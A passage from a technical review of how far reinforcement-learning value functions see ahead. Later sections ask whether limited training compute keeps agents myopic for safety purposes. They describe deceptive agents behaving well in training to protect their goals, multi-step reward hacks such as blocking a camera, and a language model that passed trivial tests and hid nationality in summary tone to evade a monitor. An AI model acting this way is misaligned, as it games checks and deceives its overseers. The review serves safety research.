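On Walker2d, value functions with nearly equal TD errors had value errors that differed thirtyfold. Ranking by TD error doesn't always mislead, since Monte Carlo targets gave both the lowest TD errors and the lowest value errors on two other robots. Fujimoto and colleagues had raised the final reward to make propagation less important, so slow propagation is probably not the main cause of these errors. TD errors can miss any error that neighbouring states share. Park and colleagues found a similar mismatch between TD error and value error in the combination lock.

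Missing data makes the problem worse. If the next state-action pair never appears in the data as a starting point, its estimate can take whatever value makes the preceding TD error zero. With training data from the noisiest version of the Humanoid policy, minimising TD error directly gave a mean squared TD error of 0.07, compared with 484 for one-step targets. But its value error was 63% of the average true value, compared with 10% for one-step targets. TD error was a better guide to value error among value functions trained by the same method and tested on the policy's own data, where the correlation for direct minimisation was between 0.74 and 0.99.

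Rawat later found the same pattern in an economic growth model, where the data covered only 11 of 4,795 possible state-action pairs. Direct minimisation reduced the squared TD error to about 1/1,500 of its level with a target network, but the two methods had nearly the same value error (7.38 and 7.31).

In *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) replied that Bellman errors are useful if the data cover every state-action pair, the errors are small enough, and the tester estimates them accurately. Random outcomes add their own variance to squared TD errors, so they trained a second network to predict the average target and measured the gap between the value function and that prediction on held-out episodes. This method worked well for choosing among trained value functions, including on Atari games.

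Their guarantee, however, is useful only when the Bellman error is very small. It limits the value error to the Bellman error divided by (1−γ)√ψ, where both errors are root mean squares and ψ is the share of the data from the rarest state-action pair. With 10,000 equally common pairs and γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a value error of at most 0.1 requires a Bellman error of at most 0.00001.

The term "TD error" is ambiguous when the value function is a neural network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) distinguishes the gap between a target and a prediction from the difference between successive predictions. The two are always equal when values are stored in a table, but they can differ in a network.

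### Ruling out other explanations

Initial values that happen to be right can make reach look longer than it is, because the estimates at distant states are accurate before training and barely change during it. Testing the untrained network reveals this, and so does the reward-change test, since the estimates at those states won't change when the reward does. Training twice from different initial values is another check, and it needs no rollouts. In the corridor with γ = 1, if one run starts with every estimate at 0 and another with every estimate at 1, the gap between their estimates at each cell is exactly the share of the reward's value that has not yet reached it.

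Generalisation from similar states can raise estimates far from the reward before step-by-step updates could carry the value there. If those estimates are right, the value function does see that far ahead, but this may not hold in unfamiliar states. The test should include states that look similar but can't lead to the reward, such as the corridor's side room, and states from episodes that were not in the training data. *VinePPO* found that the critic's errors were larger at later reasoning steps than at early ones, the opposite of what slow propagation would produce. It suggests this is because early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memory.

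If the policy rarely reaches the reward, the true effect and the estimate may both be close to zero and seem to agree. When only one episode in 1,000 reaches the reward, there is a 90% chance that all of 100 rollouts will miss it. The tester should therefore report how many rollouts reached the reward and how often the reward appeared in the training data. If the reward never appeared in the data, more updates on the same data can't make the value function see ahead to it. Saving states along successful episodes, as in step 2, gives the rollouts a better chance of reaching the reward.

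Finally, a policy may account for distant rewards without help from the value function. *Le Critique* (2026) points out that when advantages use the full return, an inaccurate critic makes policy updates noisier but doesn't bias them. The policy can then learn from a reward that the critic's estimates don't reflect. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) describes language models trained without a critic. Rollouts that compared a token with its alternatives at the same point in the text showed that training increasingly favoured the more valuable tokens.

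Such a policy chooses well at distances where the plot of estimates is flat. To check whether the critic contributes, the tester can repeat the training with the critic's estimates replaced by a constant and see whether the policy still chooses well at those distances.

Ready-made tests that score only behaviour have the same limitation. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes a task in which only the first decision matters and a chain of up to 100 steps follows it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes another of the suite's tasks, the discounting chain, in which the first action determines how long the agent waits for a reward of 1 or slightly more. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1.1 received 100 steps later is worth 0.40, so an agent that prefers an immediate 1 may have learned both values perfectly. Logging the value estimates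 for the first actions shows whether the agent made that choice because of the discount or because its value function does not see far enough ahead.

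## Whether limited training compute can be relied on to keep an agent short-sighted

Some AI safety researchers would welcome a value function that misses distant rewards, which designers usually treat as a defect. Many of the failures that worry these researchers require an agent to give up reward now for more later. The forum post *Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) describes deception as such a trade. A deceptive agent behaves well during training so that its developers leave its goals alone, and pursues those goals afterwards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would reject if they understood it. An early step might disable a sensor that a later reward depends on. A myopic agent, which ignores consequences beyond a short horizon, would seem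 to have no reason to deceive or to hack rewards in this way.

One-step learning carries value back slowly, so a modest training budget might seem to provide this protection for free.

### The case for relying on compute

The argument is strongest when the table of action values starts at zero and the agent acts greedily after k full sweeps. Rewards k or more steps away from a state then have no effect on that state's estimates.

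Discounting does not guarantee that an agent will ignore distant rewards. Suppose an agent must choose between two paths, and the only reward is a reward of 1, 200 steps down the first path. At γ = 0.9 that reward has a weight of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but an agent with exact values still takes the first path because that path's value is greater than zero. If estimates start at zero, an agent trained for only 100 sweeps still values both paths at exactly zero and has no reason to prefer either.

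The size of the reward does not affect this limit. A distant reward of a trillion would add about 700 to the exact discounted value but nothing to the estimate after 100 sweeps. This would be useful if the concern is a rare plan with an enormous payoff.

Little published work directly addresses whether a shortage of compute keeps an agent myopic. The argument above is an inference from how value iteration works, and most of the objections below are inferences from results obtained for other purposes.

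### Six ways the limit can fail

The guarantee depends on all of its assumptions, and ordinary training breaks most of them. The table gives the likely result of breaking each assumption and whether an overseer (whoever is responsible for checking the agent) would notice.

| Change | How the limit fails | Would an overseer notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values are not zero | At once | Only by tracing where the values came from |
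| Training continues | Reach grows gradually, but behaviour can change suddenly | Yes, by counting sweeps and repeating tests |
| Updates run in a better order | At once with large steps, barely with small ones | By reading the training code, not by counting updates |
| Targets are Monte Carlo or multi-step | At once with Monte Carlo, by a factor of n with n-step targets | Yes, from the settings |
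| A network generalises between states | Often at once, by an unpredictable amount | Only by measuring the values |
| The policy already plans ahead | The limit never applied | Only by testing behaviour |

After k sweeps, the starting estimates still have a weight of γ^k, and they may already reflect distant rewards if they come from an earlier run. Ten runs of 50 sweeps, each starting from the previous run's values, are equivalent to one run of 500 sweeps, but an overseer who looked only at the latest run's budget would count 50.

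Uniform starting values can also distort the agent's choices. Suppose every estimate starts at 1, γ is 0.99 and training stops after 100 sweeps. Any course of action that keeps the episode going for 100 steps is then overvalued by 0.37, while one that ends it sooner is not. The agent would give up almost that much real reward to keep its episode running, even though it was never rewarded for doing so.

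Each additional sweep of training predictably extends the reach by one step, but the agent's choices may change abruptly. Suppose a fork offers a reward of 1 now or a path to a reward of 1,000 that is 60 steps away. At γ = 0.99, the distant reward is worth 547 at the fork, but its estimate there stays at zero through sweep 60 and jumps to 547 at sweep 61.

When the agent learns from samples, the estimate rises more gradually, but the agent's choice can change even earlier relative to reach. With α = 0.1 and training data that follow the path once per episode, the path's estimate passes 1 around episode 420, and the agent switches to the path. The estimate doesn't get to half its true value until about episode 607. An overseer who measured reach at the switch would get about 41 steps and might wrongly conclude that a reward 60 steps away could not influence the agent.

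When step sizes are large and there is no frozen target network, replaying experience backward propagates value further back in time without any extra backups. Someone checking only the compute budget wouldn't notice this change or a switch to Monte Carlo targets.

Generalisation is harder to rule out, because an overseer cannot tell from the settings how far a network will spread value and would have to run the reward-change test to find out. Generalisation seems to have helped the one-step agent a lot in the humanoid maze and probably much less in the combination lock.

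Given these exceptions, a limited compute budget alone is weak evidence that a modern agent is short-sighted. It is better evidence when the agent is a value table trained from zero by a known procedure.

### A short-sighted value function in a far-sighted agent

A value function's horizon limits how far ahead an agent can plan only if the agent has no other source of foresight. A language model trained on human writing can outline a proof or a business plan before any reinforcement learning begins. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar point about short-sighted training in general, comparing it to next-token prediction, which produces models that write coherent paragraphs. A critic with a short reach limits how much further training can add to the model's ability to plan, but doesn't remove the ability it already has.

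Planning at run time also extends an agent's horizon. If an agent uses a model to search 30 steps ahead and then applies a value function that accounts for rewards up to 50 steps further on, it can respond to rewards about 80 steps away. Limiting training compute does not limit that search.

An agent that looks only M steps ahead can still carry out a longer plan if each stage brings reward soon enough. Farquhar and colleagues point out that such an agent may accidentally set up a long reward hack because the set-up is itself rewarding, and then be close enough to exploit it. They also give a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. They consider accidental hacks much less dangerous than deliberate ones, but because accidental hacks are possible, they cannot prove that a short horizon rules out long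 hacks.

### Fixed-horizon learning

A designer who wants a firm limit can build it into the learning rule. *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* trains a separate value function for each number of steps, h, with the update

V_h(s) ← V_h(s) + α[ r + γV_(h−1)(s′) − V_h(s) ]

V₀ is always zero, so V₁ learns to predict the next reward, V₂ the next two, and so on. V₁₀₀ never includes the 101st reward, however long training lasts. The effect of the initial estimates also disappears with enough training, because every estimate ultimately depends on V₀. Replaying experience in a better order makes V₁₀₀ accurate sooner but doesn't extend its horizon.

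The limit is exact when values are stored in a table. With a neural network, each target still contains only h rewards once the estimates for shorter horizons have converged, but the network could assign some of a reward's value to a distant state because it resembles one near the reward. The method also doesn't limit foresight that a policy acquired elsewhere.

A horizon of 100 requires 100 value functions and 100 updates per step. Sutton described the procedure in 1988 but did not test it because of the computation required. When the policy is fixed, ten-step targets reduce the number of value functions to ten. This saving doesn't carry over directly to choosing actions, because the agent needs to know the best action at each intermediate horizon. A network can also reduce the computation by sharing its hidden layers between all the horizons.

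The original motivation for fixed-horizon temporal-difference learning was stability rather than safety. Because no value function bootstraps from itself, errors cannot feed back into their own targets. On Baird's counterexample, a seven-state problem designed to make ordinary temporal-difference learning diverge, the weights initially appeared to diverge because all the horizons started with the same weights, but they then converged to the correct values.

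A short fixed horizon didn't prevent competent behaviour on longer tasks. In a maze where a random move replaced the agent's choice 75% of the time, the best policy took an average of about 62 steps to escape. A horizon of 8 did badly, but a horizon of 16 did considerably better than 32 or 48. The shortest route was only 14 steps, so a horizon of 16 was long enough to show which moves improved the chance of a quick exit, and it left less randomness to average out than the longer ones. On Lunar Lander, an agent with a horizon of 64 outperformed DQN even though episodes lasted about 500 steps.

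At every step, the agent looks h steps ahead from the current step. Fixed-horizon learning therefore limits which rewards can influence each decision, but not how long the resulting behaviour lasts.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar and colleagues' method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), accepts that a useful agent needs foresight but takes it from an overseer. The agent chooses the action that maximises

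r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The calculation includes no later rewards, so the agent gains nothing by preparing a hack that would earn reward only at a later step. If the approval equals the true value of acting optimally from the next state, this one-step choice is optimal. If the approval equals the value of continuing with an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

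The method can also look M steps ahead before using approval. Farquhar and colleagues contrast this cut-off with discounting, as in the argument for relying on limited compute. Rewards beyond the cut-off have no direct influence, while discounted rewards fade smoothly. When M is above 1, however, they note that distant rewards can still affect the present choice indirectly, because the rewards within the agent's window depend on its next few actions, and training shapes those actions using rewards that lie further away. Fixed-horizon learning avoids this in its targets, because each horizon assumes that the next action is best for a horizon one step shorter.

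#### A grid with a camera

One experiment comes closest to testing limited compute directly. The program starts with a table of values set to zero, runs M sweeps of value iteration and then acts greedily. This deliberately imposes the limit that a small compute budget would impose by accident.

The agent moves on a four-by-four grid for up to 50 steps. It receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can push both boxes in if it first blocks the camera's line of sight with a box. The approval comes from the value function of a policy that behaves as intended, with varying amounts of random noise added.

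The agent pushed in a single box when M = 1 and approval was accurate. Reward hacking became more common as M grew. With noisier approval, the agent needed a larger M to perform well, but even at high noise some values of M gave strong performance without hacking. With no approval, it needed a larger M to complete the task.

Limiting compute doesn't provide approval, so that last condition is the relevant comparison. It suggests that limited compute helps only when the harmful plan is longer than the useful one and the number of sweeps happens to fall between their lengths. In a version of the grid where blocking the camera took two or three boxes, hacking began at larger values of M. Farquhar and colleagues note that designers usually won't know how many steps a hack requires and so would have to choose M conservatively.

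Another version used PPO and began with a policy that always blocked the camera. Under MONA, the policy unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour, so MONA changed what training rewarded rather than merely keeping the agent from discovering the hack. Limited compute would probably not make an agent unlearn the hack, because with little training, an agent keeps an existing habit unless a nearby reward favours a different action.

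#### Two tasks for a language model

The other experiments trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. In each, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards, but MONA didn't pass the second step's reward back to the first.

In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first reward depended on whether the tests were valid and correct, but not on whether they were thorough. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically repeated one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted and wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. Across ten random seeds per method, MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

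In the loan task, the model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's finances predicted the correct answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA scored about 0.4 in five runs, while ordinary training scored higher without triggering the monitor.

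The ordinary agent had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not.

The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. The researchers had a frozen copy of the model complete each loan decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent then learned to influence the frozen model through its tone, even though it still optimised only one step.

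These two tasks show the effect of cutting a single link between steps, so they provide little evidence about long horizons. MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as hard-coding the expected answers to tests. And it may give up good strategies that no overseer would recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it for 2025 systems, and proposed it for later ones whose plans humans can't reliably evaluate.

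### Long-term behaviour with a discount factor of zero

A one-step horizon can fail to keep an agent short-sighted even when the designer sets it explicitly. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020) with a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. The table shows the agent's reward at each step.

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
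|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the immediate reward by 0.5 and raises the next step's reward by 1. An agent with γ = 0 should ignore the later gain and always defect. Agents trained with an ordinary policy-gradient method at γ = 0 almost always defected.

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations and short intervals between replacements, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each agent's learning rule was still completely short-sighted.

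One reason is that the replacement step works on a longer time-scale. An agent that cooperated a moment ago is now collecting the benefit, so it scores higher when the program compares agents. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer learning rule that maximised total reward over an interval of steps. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

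The other reason is a correlation between an agent's present action and its previous one, which can mislead a learner even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this with Q-learning at γ = 0. Their agent chose at random 10% of the time and estimated each action's value as the average of all that action's past rewards. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

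This can persist because the estimated value of defecting rises and falls in a cycle. While the agent mostly cooperates, its occasional defections usually follow cooperation and earn 0.5, so the estimate for defecting rises. Once it exceeds the estimate for cooperating, the agent starts to defect repeatedly. Each defection now follows another and earns −0.5, which lowers the estimate until the agent returns to cooperating. In the runs that failed, both estimates hovered around −0.07.

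This failure depended on the agents' starting conditions. Across 30 runs, ten agents mostly cooperated. The researchers had given each one an artificial memory of mutual defection and started it in the cooperative state, and without that preparation the agents always defected. But once cooperation was established, it lasted through runs of 50,000 steps.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy was to rotate the agents through different copies of the environment, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever agent arrived next. This stopped Q-learning from settling into cooperation and greatly reduced cooperation under population-based training. Rotation didn't work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training predicted users' clicks more accurately but also changed their interests more.

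The experiment didn't limit compute, so applying its results to a compute limit is an inference. Selection between agents acts on the results of their behaviour and doesn't require value to propagate back through their estimates. It could therefore favour far-sighted behaviour even in agents whose value functions have been updated for only a few sweeps.

### Routes to long-term goals proposed on the Alignment Forum

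Researchers on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety, mostly use "myopic" to mean caring only about the current training episode. An agent that is myopic in this sense could still plan over thousands of steps within an episode. Their arguments about myopia therefore concern a different limit on foresight from the one set by the number of sweeps, but several describe foresight that doesn't need backward propagation.

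*Non-myopia stories* (2023) collects six such routes, using the example of an AI rewarded each evening for the stamps it collected that day.

The AI might acquire long-term goals by imitating a person or character who has them. Training might also favour "collect stamps" over "collect stamps until midnight" because the goal without a deadline is simpler. Neither process depends on how far a reward has propagated through a value function.

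The reward may also contain a forecast. Suppose a human judge scores each new software feature by how many users it is likely to attract over the coming years. An agent that learns to make the same forecast will choose features for their long-term effects, even if it optimises only the immediate score. MONA deliberately relies on this effect. Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), similarly argues that training for long-term goals makes goals that extend beyond the episode more likely, whether the episodes are long or are short but designed to encourage long-term optimisation.

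Selection across training runs is another route to far-sighted behaviour, for which the post cites Krueger and colleagues. The post suggests that engineers who tune their settings and keep the best results may be applying a weaker form of this selection, but it leaves open whether the effect is strong enough to matter. By a simple count, choosing the best of 100 runs supplies less than 7 bits of information, which is far too little to specify a complicated plan but perhaps enough to favour one existing tendency over another.

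An agent that cares only about the present might also act as if it cared about the future. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. If the agent believes that its earlier copies reason as it does, it may treat its own decision not to press the button as evidence that they didn't press it either, in which case it avoids losing 10 points. Uncertainty about the current step can have a similar effect. If pressing the button instead takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, an agent that thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being past that step does better by not pressing it. *Non-myopia stories* replies that short-sighted training would select against such reasoning whenever it lowered the immediate reward.

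The last route to a long-term goal is deception. Suppose the stamp collector wants only blue stamps and loses reward by passing up the others. If it began to care about the long term, it might collect every colour during training to avoid being changed, and so earn more reward. Training could then reinforce the long-term goal. Training might instead correct the preference for blue, but the post argues that extending the goal into the future may be a smaller change than encoding a complicated objective correctly.

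Commenters disagreed about how likely these routes are. One ranked a bias towards simple long-term goals as the most likely and trade between copies as the least, but thought the most likely cause of non-myopia overall was that developers wouldn't try hard to prevent it. Another cited the Q-learning result to correct a claim that nobody had observed non-myopia without an outer selection loop. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* expected ordinary policy-gradient training to teach reward-seeking agents to defect, and expected collusion mainly where developers select whole policies.

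Commenters disagreed at greater length about what selection would produce. One argued that it would reinforce habits that had led to stamps in the past, not create an agent that predicts the results of its actions and picks the best. Another replied that selection would favour planners, because they can respond to a change before experiencing its consequences. The first doubted this would hold in more complex settings, where an agent's predictions may be too inaccurate to optimise against. If selection or training does produce a planner, its horizon will depend on how far ahead its predictions remain accurate, and cannot be determined by counting backups in its value function.
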